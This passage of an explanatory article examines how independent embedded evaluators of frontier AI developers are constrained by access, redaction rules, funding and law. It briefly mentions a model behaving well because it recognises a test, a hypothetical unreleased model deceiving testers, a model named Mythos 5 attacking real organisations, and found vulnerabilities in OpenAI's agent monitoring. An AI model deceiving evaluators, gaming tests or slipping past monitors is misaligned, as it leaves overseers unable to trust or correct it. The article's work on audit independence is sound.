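| Choosing the question | METR controlled its methods, but Anthropic dropped one check | Four agreed claims about whether models undermine oversight | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Reaching the model | Records and interviews | Selected released and unreleased models, and versions saved during training | A handful of models, at least one of them internal |
| Seeing unfavourable results | Private risk report and internal data | Training records and behaviour that monitors flagged | Selected tests and many past transcripts |
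| Publishing without approval | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Keeping pay and access | No payment; future access uncertain | Four-month pilot | No payment; six-week pilot, with a larger study intended for 2027 |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide the most important finding. If Transluce found that three released models behaved well and an unreleased one deceived its testers, its public report could cover only the released models. Transluce may disclose that a restriction affected its conclusions, but the public would not learn what was wrong. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management would know. Apollo Research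 argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

OpenAI also keeps some control over what the assessors can access and publish. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. This rule protects Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake, but it could also let OpenAI hold back an embarrassing account. OpenAI approves Transluce's individual assessors and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

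METR has more freedom on its first question. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful actions) and will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run. METR and another group, Redwood Research, had already spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system that watches the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected production, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

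### Payment and other ties

In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more truthfully when the plants no longer chose and paid them. METR comes closest to that arrangement. It is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large numbers of free tokens (usage credits for the companies' models). Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

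Social ties, as well as money, could bias an evaluator. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end METR's access at will. METR's published criticisms partly answer the objection about bias, but they don't answer the one about access.

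Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a developer or depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

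Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to that of a contractor. Its researchers will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make improvements. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Apollo Research also has a commercial side, and advertises a product called Watcher on the page that announces its pilot.

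### The developers' case

Developers argue that they can't publish everything or admit everyone, because some details of a model could help criminals or competitors, and each outside organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR's experience supports the concern about theft. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed METR's systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

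Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report on similar grounds. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is plausible for figures on training methods, but only people who have seen the redacted material can judge whether the reason applies. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

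Few people have the skills to check developers' evidence. An assessor has to understand how a test can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well because it recognises the test. A hurried or inexpert audit might give the public false confidence. These are good reasons to train more assessors, and the planned spending by Anthropic and Accenture may help, but they don't justify requiring a competent assessor to get a developer's approval before publishing.

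Developers also want to find dangerous faults, because a model that attacks real organisations, as Mythos 5 did in July, can harm its developer as well as its victims. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. But developers may not want the public to know about the faults they find. Goodfire can help OpenAI fix a model without publishing an unfavourable result, whereas a regulator deciding whether to trust the model needs to see that result.

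### What the law adds

Almost all these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling that pledge. The laws that apply to leading developers mostly require disclosure, and only the European rules come close to requiring an outside test.

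The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious, wide-scale risks. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models as well, unless the model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer still picks the evaluator, and the second exception could apply often while experts are scarce.

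The AI Office has stronger powers under the Act itself. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A developer that dislikes the findings can't end that access. METR earns a small part of its income from advising the AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, so it may help a regulator while relying on developers' goodwill for other work.

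California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third parties took part, but it doesn't require an outside evaluation. Developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using models internally, and these summaries cover some of what Transluce can't publish. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties and creates a state office to oversee them.

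A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The government has considerable leverage, since it used export controls that month to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis in which the result counts as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a government test can inform a decision about release without giving the public any evidence.

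The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel a developer to produce records that no embedded assessor has seen, and compare them with what the developer told its customers. The developer is then liable for its safety claims, as a lender is for what it says in a refusal letter. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry hasn't established that either company broke the law, and an agency looking for deception may never examine whether a model is safe.

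### Grading the assurance

The statement "independent experts assessed the model" could describe a six-week review of selected tests or a year of unrestricted access. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four levels of assurance to make such differences clear. At the lowest level, the audit is limited in length and the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. The highest level is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level as a baseline for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

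By that standard, the OpenAI pilots look close to the bottom of the scale, which isn't a criticism if their reports make it clear. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A report could include both the audit's level on the scale, to show how much deception it could have withstood, and its working conditions, so that readers can check whether that level is justified. Charnock and colleagues make the related proposal that assessors get deeper access when the stakes are higher.

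Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes here in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anybody could clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Training may also have taught models to do well on the tests companies report. Assessors of AI developers often have to invent their methods and then ask readers to trust their judgment, whereas the engineers in Gujarat knew what to measure in a chimney and financial auditors have published standards.

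Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can dispute it and standards can develop. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows why this would help. The main analysis of benchmark scores found that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted, so an outside researcher who prefers 1.3 cannot check whether that evidence rules it out.
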